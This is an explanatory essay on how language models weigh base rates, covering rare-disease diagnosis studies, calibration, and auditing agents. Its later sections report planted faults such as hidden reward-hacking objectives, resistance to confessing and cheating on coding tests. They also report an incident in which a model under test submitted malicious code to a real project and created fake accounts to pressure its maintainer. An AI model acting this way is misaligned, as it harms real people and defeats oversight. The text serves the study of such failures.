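A model can reach a wrong probability by starting from a bad estimate or by responding badly to evidence. Coin flips make these two errors easier to separate because the correct answer is known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open-weight models sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favored heads. In one family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger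 models were about as biased as smaller ones.

The researchers then added sequences of earlier flips. To see what Bayes' rule requires, suppose a model's initial belief is equivalent to having seen 7 heads and 3 tails. Its estimate for the next flip is then

(7 + heads seen) / (10 + flips seen)

For a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, the estimate starts at 70%, falls to 45% after 10 typical flips and is still too high, at 25%, after 100.

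Seeing three example flips considerably improved the models' estimates of a coin's bias, although even 100 didn't remove the error completely. In another test, the coin changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. The models adjusted roughly like a Bayesian who gives flips less weight as they get older. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error came from poor priors rather than poor updating.

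This is encouraging only where evidence accumulates. A diagnostician may have a single decisive test result rather than a hundred coin flips, which leaves little opportunity to correct a bad prior. GPT-4's answer in the cardiac case also shows that a model with a good prior can still update badly when it has to judge the strength of the evidence itself.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. Their final answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

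But in 99% to 100% of the trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the surgeon must be the doctor whatever the prior. A similar estimate could hide a rare cause. If a model treats a finding as impossible in a certain disease, that finding rules out the disease, whatever the base rate or other evidence.

The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When Claude began by estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, its final probability was always 100%, but when it began by giving its priors, the median was 95%. These probabilities may therefore differ from what the model would assume in an ordinary diagnosis.

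### Stated and recalled base rates

If models ignore the base rate in the prompt and rely on one they learned in training, that could reconcile some of the conflicting results. Suppose a model has learned that a fault causes 1% of incidents, but an engineer tells it that the fault causes 10% at this company. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of the fault, its probability is 85% with the stated rate but only 34% with the learned one. A model that uses the learned rate names a more common fault instead, and we could describe its error as neglecting the stated rate or as trusting the learned one too much.

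The coin experiment fits this explanation for models without post-training. When Gupta and colleagues told these models how often the coin landed on heads, the models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Before post-training, the models in Laubrock's experiment also adjusted their estimates too little in response to a stated rate.

The explanation works less well for the assistants people use. In the coin experiment, the stated rate had more effect on models trained to follow instructions, especially when it was 0% or 100%, though they still leaned toward heads. Most of Laubrock's post-trained models responded too strongly, and GPT-4 solved the formal problem correctly. But assistants don't always use a stated rate, since the model in *DIAG* ignored how many parts each machine made.

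In 24 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% left the balance of answers unchanged, because the model gave the same answer to almost every text at both rates. The underlying log odds still shifted, so a researcher who recorded only the answers could have wrongly concluded that these models ignored the base rate.

None of these experiments measured how a single model weighs a learned rate against a stated one when diagnosing a fault or disease. Laubrock compared two stated rates, so any learned rate canceled out. The test for over-weighting described earlier could measure this weighing if researchers first asked the model how common each cause is, then gave it rates above and below that estimate.

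Warning a model about its biases does not reliably reduce them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on a mixture of judgment problems, including some about base rates. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on these problems by 4.4%. That figure covers several biases, so the effect on base-rate problems alone could differ.

### How an average hides rare causes

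A user who can't check a model's prior may look at its confidence instead. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so that, as *When Confidence Fails* (2026) explains, predictions made with probability *p* are correct about *p* of the time. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

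calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 cases and is 90% confident every time. It gets 901 of the 990 common cases right and none of the 10 rare ones:

| Cases | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 common | 91.0% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 10 rare | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |
| All 1,000 | 90.1% | 90% | 0.001 |

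The overall error is almost zero, but the confidence is useless for patients with the rare disease. This can happen even when a model reasons well. The perfect reasoner in the first software example is right as often as it expects to be over all 1,000 incidents. But it can't tell which ten are the rare ones, so it misses them with an average confidence of about 87%.

A large calibration error on rare cases is therefore a warning to users, but it shows a fault in the model only if the model is also overconfident on other cases in a way that rules out this innocent explanation. So studies need to report calibration for common and rare diseases side by side.

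### Calibration by prevalence

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported results this way for 2,000 cases from the Phenopacket Store. It defined an ultra-rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000, a looser definition than Nguyen and colleagues used. Each language model received a list of findings and returned up to five diseases with a confidence for each. The table shows how often the first answer was right for some of the systems. The last two are Exomiser, scored here on naming the right gene instead of the disease, and a similar program the researchers wrote.

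| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's calibration error was 0.42 on the less rare diseases and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly 80% in both groups, while its accuracy fell from about 41% to 4%. A perfect reasoner's overconfidence on ultra-rare diseases would instead be balanced by underconfidence on the others.

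The model's stated confidence was still useful for ranking its answers. On ultra-rare diseases, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. The probability the model assigned to the words in its answer was much less useful. Correct answers usually had the more probable wording on the less rare diseases (AUROC 0.79), but wrong answers tended to have it on ultra-rare ones (AUROC 0.36). This could be because familiar disease names are easier to predict, though Jiang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

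Better confidence estimates can't make a model's accepted answers reliable if the model is rarely right. If 4.6% of its first answers are correct and a hospital accepts only the most confident 10%, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be correct, even if the model ranks its answers perfectly. The hospital would also struggle to check the confidence estimates. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy for the top 10% of answers would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases.

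The drop in accuracy could come from how rare the diseases are or from how little people have written about them. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disease, makes up more than a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When the researchers weighted every disease equally, the small models were about 2 to 6 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the ultra-rare ones, down from 9 to 25 times.

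They then compared diseases with similar numbers of published cases in the collection, using that number as a rough measure of how much attention a disease gets. The gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases barely changed, which suggests that attention doesn't explain all of it. But one of their two comparisons had only 13 matched pairs, and the number of published cases is an imperfect measure of how much training text covers a disease. They also cite a contrary result from RareArena, a 2026 benchmark. Its creators found that accuracy didn't decline as diseases got rarer, and they linked accuracy to how often a disease appears in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

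The matching program's much smaller drop suggests that the findings often contain enough evidence to identify an ultra-rare disease. Its 25.6% may be too high because some of its disease profiles draw on the same publications as the test cases. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, the figure falls to 5.2%. Even if 25.6% is accurate, the comparison can't show whether the language models lack knowledge of these diseases or give them too low a prior.

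Counting which wrong answers a system gives would help show whether it prefers common ones, but such counts are rare. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) provides one for a system that assigns diagnosis codes, grouping diagnoses by the first letter of their code in the International Classification of Diseases. When the correct letter was rare, the system often chose a frequent one instead, and this problem remained even as overall accuracy improved. A preference for common answers would produce this pattern, but so could weak evidence in the rare cases. The system also combines a trained classifier with a language model, so any such preference may come from the classifier.

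## Doctors who use a model's diagnosis of a rare disease

A doctor usually makes the final diagnosis, so the harm from a model's miss depends on what the doctor does with its answer. The miss does no harm if the doctor finds the disease anyway, and the model merely fails to help if the doctor would have missed it too. The worst outcome is that a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of the model's answer. In two recent experiments, doctors identified rare diseases more often after seeing a model's answer, but the experiments provide much less evidence about how often a wrong answer misleads them.

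### How long patients wait without a model

Doctors often take years to recognize a rare disease. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 European patients and relatives and found an average of 4.7 years between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. In *Rare diseases in Brazil*, de Oliveira, Broch and colleagues (2026) found an average of 6.2 years among 5,984 Brazilian patients. They cite averages for other countries ranging from 4.3 years in China to 7.6 in the United States. A minority of very long searches raises these averages. The median was 9 months in Europe and 2.9 years in Brazil.

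Patients in the European survey first saw a doctor after about five months on average, so most of the delay came after that visit. Seventy-three percent of respondents said that the symptoms had at some point been attributed to another disease or to psychological causes, or not taken seriously.

Batista, Valente and colleagues (2026), in *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, found average delays ranging from about one year for myasthenia gravis to almost 26 years for an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. How recognizable a disease is may affect the delay more than exactly how rare it is. Faye and colleagues found no significant difference in delay between diseases that affect more than 1 person in 100,000 and those that affect fewer, but their survey included only people who were eventually diagnosed.

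### Why people overlook rare targets

Rarity can make people miss things even when they know exactly what to look for. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, forbidden items in baggage and signs of cancer in medical images.

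Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, where about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

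Kunar describes two explanations for the effect. One is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Stopping early means they fail to gather enough evidence. The other is that they demand more evidence before they report a target. Under Bayes' rule, a rare cause does need more evidence, but demanding it may be the wrong policy when a miss could be fatal.

The mammogram results suggest that the radiologists both lowered their standard of evidence in the laboratory and searched better. If they had only lowered their standard of evidence, their false alarms would have risen from 20% to about 42%, according to a standard model of such decisions, but they rose only to 27%. Other differences between the laboratory and the clinic could also have affected the result. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose mind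 wandering as another cause, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy. Reading a patient's notes also differs from searching an image, so these percentages may not apply to diagnosing rare diseases.

### Rare blood diseases and 28 physicians

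*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested models and physicians on patients from a large Chinese hospital. The researchers took 158 admission records covering nine rare blood diseases and removed any statement of the diagnosis. Seven models then listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Doubao 1.5 Pro, an experimental version of Gemini, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Qwen-Max. o1-preview did best, with the right disease in its list in 70.3% of cases.

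In the second part, 28 physicians each diagnosed five of these patients, all with different diseases. For each patient, a physician first gave a diagnosis from the record alone, then gave a second one after seeing o1's ten suggestions, and a third after reading its reasoning. The article's main text reports the results as significance tests and plots of scores, not as percentages of correct diagnoses:

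| Physicians (seven in each group) | Change after seeing the list | Change after also seeing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recently finished residency | Improved (p = 0.01) | Improved (p = 0.003) |
| Attending physicians outside hematology | Improved (p = 0.001) | Improved (p < 0.001) |
| Attending hematologists | No significant change | No significant change |
| Consultant hematologists | No significant change | No significant change |

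Before seeing the list, the two less specialized groups did significantly worse than the blood specialists, but afterwards the differences were no longer significant. The specialists started with high scores, so they had little room to improve. Groups of seven are also too small to rule out a modest benefit for them.

Most of the gain came from the list. The reasoning added no significant improvement, which suggests that the physicians mainly needed the name of the disease. Once they had it, many could recognize that it fitted the patient. This resembles the actinomycosis case, where a model could name the disease but did so only after the prompt was changed.

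### When the model's list lacks the right disease

In the blood-disease study, a model's list counts as "biased" whenever it lacks the right diagnosis. The label covers every kind of miss, so it doesn't show that the model gave too much weight to common diseases.

When the model's list lacked the right disease, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as when the list contained the disease (confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Showing the model's reasoning did not help, as the odds ratio was then about 54.

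Much of the effect in these ratios is unavoidable, because a physician who starts with the wrong diagnosis can copy the right one only from a list that contains it. The ratios also combine physicians who got no help with physicians who abandoned a better answer, so they don't show how many correct diagnoses physicians gave up because of the model.

Physicians also rated the model's information much lower when the list lacked the right disease. But they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that physicians could have spotted a bad list in time.

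Kunar's experiments show how a tool can mislead people who rely on it. Students with brief training searched mammograms for cancer while a computer aid marked suspicious areas. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. The students missed the most cancers when the aid marked nothing. In one experiment, they missed fewer when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared immediately, and false alarms did not increase.

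The physicians in the blood-disease study also gave their own diagnosis first. A wrong list might do more harm in a hospital where doctors read the model's answer before forming an opinion. If doctors can decide when to consult the model, they might often not use it. When Kunar gave students that choice, they consulted the aid for only 34% of the images.

### Forty orthopedic diseases and 42 physicians

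Li, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*) used symptom descriptions from a national registry to write one short case for each of 40 rare diseases that orthopedic doctors may encounter. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. The researchers chose Claude to assist the doctors because only Claude listed the right disease among its alternatives in a case where all three leading models got the main diagnosis wrong.

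On the same day, 27 intermediate and 15 senior orthopedic physicians diagnosed all 40 cases twice, first without any reference material. In the second round, they saw Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief explanation for each case, along with a warning that Claude could be wrong. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% for the intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% for the senior ones. Every physician improved, by between 17.5 and 35 percentage points.

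Senior orthopedic physicians gained about as much as intermediate ones, whereas in the blood-disease study only the less specialized physicians clearly gained. The senior orthopedic physicians were not specialists in most of the diseases in their study, and they started with far more room to improve.

Li and colleagues also counted the cases that more than half of each group got right. We can use those counts to separate the 36 cases that Claude diagnosed correctly from the 4 that it did not:

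| Groups in which most physicians were right | Claude right: before | Claude right: after | Claude wrong: before | Claude wrong: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 16 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior physicians only | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither group | 13 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Nearly all the improvement came in cases that Claude diagnosed correctly. The senior physicians improved in only one case where Claude's main diagnosis was wrong, and in that case Claude had listed the right disease as an alternative. Listing several possible diagnoses can therefore help doctors find the right one when the model's first choice is wrong.

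Across all 1,680 pairs of answers (42 doctors and 40 cases), 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. This is only limited evidence that doctors can resist bad advice, because Claude rarely contradicted a correct answer. At most half of each group had been right on any of the four cases that Claude missed, so Claude contradicted no more than 80 of the 808 answers that were correct at first.

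In at least 269 pairs, the physician saw the correct main diagnosis from Claude and still gave a different answer. Physicians were wrong in 437 pairs after seeing Claude's answer, and at most 168 of these came from the four cases that Claude missed. Some of the 269 answers may have been close, because the scoring rejected names that were too broad or too narrow. Both groups were still less accurate with Claude's help than Claude was alone.

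The size of the gain is uncertain because no comparison group diagnosed the cases twice without Claude. Some physicians might have improved by thinking about a case again, and many would normally have consulted a textbook or a database. The cases also contained no X-rays or other images. Orthopedic doctors rely on these, and having them might have raised their accuracy in the first stage.

### Whether doctors and models miss the same cases

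Two diagnosticians can correct each other only if they miss different cases. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 100 patients with rare diseases, and each gets 70 right:

| How their misses overlap | Cases both miss | Most the pair could get right |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the same 30 cases | 30 | 70 |
| Their misses are independent | 9 | 91 |
| They never miss the same case | 0 | 100 |

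The doctor and model together achieve the totals in the last column only if the doctor always recognizes which of them is right. If their misses are independent, the model is right and the doctor wrong in 21 cases, and the reverse is true in another 21. A doctor who always follows the model gets 70 cases right, the same as one who always ignores it. If the doctor accepts half of the model's useful corrections and abandons a tenth of their own correct diagnoses when the model's differs, they get about 78 right.

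In the orthopedic study, Claude and the physicians missed the same cases more often than chance would produce. In 17 of the 40 cases, most physicians in both groups initially missed the diagnosis, and all four of Claude's misses were among those 17. If Claude's misses had been spread at random, all four would have fallen there only about 3% of the time. Claude could help the physicians with many cases, but there was no case in which most of them could have corrected Claude.

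In the blood-disease study, too, the models tended to do better on patients whose doctors had done better. The researchers scored the diagnosis that the hospital's doctors had made at admission, and this score had a correlation of 0.57 with whether the models' lists contained the right disease. But in some cases a model listed the right disease after the doctor had leaned toward a wrong one, and in others the doctor was entirely right and the model's list lacked the disease.

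Part of this overlap probably arises because some diseases are hard to diagnose. Another part may arise because the models read notes that the doctors had written. A doctor who doesn't suspect a disease may not ask about its signs, and the notes will then contain less evidence of it. Records of the four diseases that were hardest for the models contained significantly fewer diagnostic keywords than records of the other diseases. A model that questions patients directly might miss different cases from the doctor, though it could also fail to ask the right questions.

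### Patients who mostly have common diseases

Every patient in both experiments had a rare disease, unlike in ordinary practice. The physicians may have noticed this and become readier to name rare diseases, as the radiologists found more cancers when half of the mammograms showed cancer. If so, the experiments overstate how often doctors would recognize these diseases without a model, and perhaps how readily they would accept a model's suggestion of a rare disease.

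The experiments also can't measure false alarms. In the orthopedic study, 36 of Claude's 40 main diagnoses were right, but among ordinary patients, false alarms can easily outnumber the rare diseases that a model finds, as in the earlier example of the quiz prompt used in a clinic. Doctors who learn that most of a model's rare suggestions are wrong may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

The opposite problem could arise with common cases. If a model is right about nearly all of them, its mistakes are rare, and doctors may overlook them as people overlook rare targets in images. Neither experiment tested this.

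A hospital could measure both effects by slipping a few confirmed rare cases into doctors' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and comparing the doctors' diagnoses with and without a model's answer. The cases would have to arrive slowly so that doctors didn't come to expect them. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert 100 mammograms, and a patient's full history would be harder to disguise than a mammogram.

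## Finding unknown failures in AI systems

People who examine a new AI model have no list of its possible failures, whereas doctors can look up diseases in a database and engineers know most of the ways a server fails. The model may misbehave in a way that no earlier model did, and nobody knows how common the familiar kinds of misbehavior are. Developers now give part of this work to investigator agents, language models that use tools to examine another AI model for unwanted behavior. In a benchmark of 56 deliberately faulty models, an agent that could only chat with the model failed to name the fault in almost two thirds of its attempts. In the cases researchers describe, agents fail mainly because they search poorly or leave evidence unused, and there are only scattered signs that they prefer familiar faults.

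### Planting a fault and looking for it

Researchers can score an investigator only if they know what is wrong with the model, so they train the fault into it themselves. In an early test of this kind in 2025, a team at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. Four teams of people who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can compare tools over thousands of attempts.

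AuditBench contains 14 behaviors that researchers planted in language models. One model agrees with users who are wrong, another quietly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers trained each behavior into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions differ in how the model learned the behavior (from documents describing it or from sample conversations showing it) and in how strongly it was trained not to admit to the behavior when asked.

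The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It prompts the faulty model until it has written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then makes ten guesses about the planted behavior. A second language model checks whether any of the ten is right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each faulty model and each set of tools.

The score is therefore a top-10 accuracy, so an agent can get credit even if it ranks an unfamiliar fault too low. The agent is also told from the start that somebody planted a behavior. In a real audit, the model may have no serious fault, or several.

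### Success by tool and by behavior

The agent could always chat with the faulty model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. Three of the tools draw out text that an ordinary chat would not produce. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the answers.

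| Tools | Attempts in which the agent named the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The advantage came from trying many varied prompts.

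Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Batch text completion found more than 80% of the behaviors that models learned from documents. In the hardest group, models learned the behaviors from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A high score on one kind of planted fault is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find another kind, even when the behavior is the same.

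Sheshadri and colleagues also give results for some individual behaviors. The first two rows of this table cover all four versions of the model and the last two cover a single version:

| Planted behavior | Chat only | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could be used to harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
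| Expresses skepticism about AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 (sparse autoencoder) |
| Expresses skepticism about AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (batch text completion) |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into concepts that people can label. Here it pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects until the bias appeared. The researchers had used this faulty model while developing their tools, so the score of 8 out of 16 may overstate how well the tool would do on a new case.

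Another planted behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, was not among those used for development. The agent rarely found it by chatting, since few people would think to claim a particular employer. With batch user sampling, the faulty model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on these messages and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

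### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Some tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's score. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three ways it arises. Similarly, in the cloud-failure audit, the agent had evidence for nearly every component it got wrong.

Agents may rarely use a tool that is available to them. When they had text completion without the helper model, they didn't try it at all in two thirds of their attempts. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the batch version reliably found.

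A tool can also distract an agent from a better line of inquiry. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the faulty model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. The change meant to make models honest did even more harm, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those instead of the real ones.

Finally, an agent may have the evidence and fail to turn it into the right hypothesis. One faulty model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed concepts related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among the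 many possibilities.

### Wrong guesses and familiar faults

Investigator agents' success rates do not follow the pattern expected if they favored familiar faults. Such agents should find well-known faults more easily than odd ones, and their wrong guesses should cluster on the well-known ones. Chatting agents named sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 27% of attempts, even though it is one of the best-documented faults of language models. They named the unusual concern for animals in 94%. How easily a behavior appears in a short exchange seems to matter more than how familiar it is. Flattery and self-promotion are familiar and easy to find, but they also appear in ordinary replies.

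One of the wrong guesses looks like a preference for familiar diagnoses. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

Sycophancy could be a sound first guess. Suppose the summary is three times as probable for a model that grows peppier as for a sycophantic one, but sycophancy is 100 times as common among real models. Sycophancy is then about 33 times as likely. But the agent had ten guesses, and growing peppier fits the summary well enough that it should have been one of them. The agents may have considered the enthusiasm fully explained once they had a familiar name for it.

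Another wrong guess came from the tool, Petri. Agents that read Petri's summaries often tested whether the model was trying to preserve itself, a standard worry in AI safety. Agents without the summaries almost never raised the idea, so it wasn't their default. Petri had run its standard 106 scenarios, which people wrote largely around high-stakes chances for sabotage. Because people choose tests that look for faults they already fear, a diagnosis can be biased toward familiar faults even if the model making the diagnosis has no such prior.

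These examples don't show how often each wrong guess occurred. AuditBench also can't measure *a*, the weight on the prior, because it plants every behavior in the same number of models and gives the agent no frequencies. Researchers could run the test for over-weighting described earlier if they planted sycophancy in 50 models and growing peppiness in one, told the agent these numbers, and knew how strongly each model shows its behavior.

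### Faults that hardly show

An investigator can't be blamed for missing a fault that leaves no evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every faulty version of Llama showed its faulty behavior more often than the original model did. A behavior could pass this check and still be rare.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter filter in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They worked with a smaller set of AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B and kept only those that clearly displayed the planted behavior compared with the original Qwen. Seven models remained, each with a different behavior. These results don't show how many of the Llama models would pass the filter, but they suggest treating AuditBench's misses with care, because some may reflect weak evidence. For the same reason, cloud researchers discard injected faults that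 produce no symptoms.

Their own method tests a suspicion that the auditor already has. The auditor writes a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior and trains the model on them, but lets the training change only a small fraction *p* of the adjustable numbers. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up under this restriction, while one without it should need more. The result is a ratio:

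recovered share = behavior after limited training / behavior after full training

Suppose a judge scores the behavior at 8 after full training. If limited training brings one model to 6 and another to 1, their ratios are 0.75 and 0.125, and the first model probably already had the tendency. The comparison can't separate the models if limited training changes too few parameters for either to learn the behavior, or so many that both do.

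The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen, most clearly when *p* was between 10% and 20%. The examples did not have to match the planted behavior exactly. For the model that was skeptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of advanced AI. An auditor with a roughly correct suspicion might therefore still get a positive result.

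They also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched automatically for strange behavior in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it couldn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims of running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

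The method strengthens the evidence for a hypothesis someone has already proposed. Nobody needs to know which prompt triggers a behavior, but someone still has to think of the behavior. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and no language model chose what to test.

### Which agent, and which step

Many AI systems consist of several agents that pass work to one another. When such a system fails, finding the agent and the step that went wrong is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task called Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

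The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. These figures come from older models, so they are a starting point for the field but a poor guide to what current models can do.

The two figures differ partly because there are more steps than agents to choose from. In a log with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess would be right about the agent 25% of the time and about the step 2% of the time. Relative to chance, the 14.2% score for steps is the more impressive one, but it is still little help to an engineer who wants to repair the system.

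As in cloud systems, an early mistake can surface much later in another agent's work. The scores cover where a failure began but not how common that kind of mistake is, so they don't show whether models blame common mistakes too readily. The definition of a decisive error also implies that any diagnosis can be checked by correcting the suspected step, rerunning the system from there, and seeing whether it still fails.

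### A real failure that people diagnosed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this kind of check on a failure in one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. An alarm for unusual transfers, like a record of a healthy server's normal behavior, can catch a new kind of failure because nobody needs to have foreseen the fault.

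In the test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

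The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise, which suggested that it attacked because it did not think the target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

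If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. After the researchers added roughly four facts about the target, the model was more likely than not to answer that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. Yet even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every sample. Also adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

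Lack of information about the target is thus a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, favoring conclusions that allowed it to finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random misreadings of the evidence should sometimes have favored the opposite conclusion. In one argument, Mythos 5 inferred from the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants that an AI agent ran the project. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

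The replay started when the model was about to submit the code, so it shows only that new facts did not stop an attack already under way. They might have prevented one from starting. The model's answer to a direct question may also differ from what guided its actions during the task. The researchers describe their evidence about the deeper cause in training as relatively indirect. After an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 showed similar biased reasoning, Anthropic examined its training and could not identify a single root cause either.

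In the AISI investigation, researchers chose the hypothesis, wrote the added facts and interpreted the results, while language models simulated the software tools' replies and helped sort the transcripts. The investigation is therefore not evidence about how well models diagnose failures. It does show how much of a diagnosis AuditBench leaves out, since an AuditBench agent only has to name the behavior, not explain it.

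Once people had described the failure, a model could look for it on a large scale, which is much easier than being the first to suspect it. Järviniemi and colleagues used their version of Petri to have Claude Opus 5 run 100 simulated scenarios modeled on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

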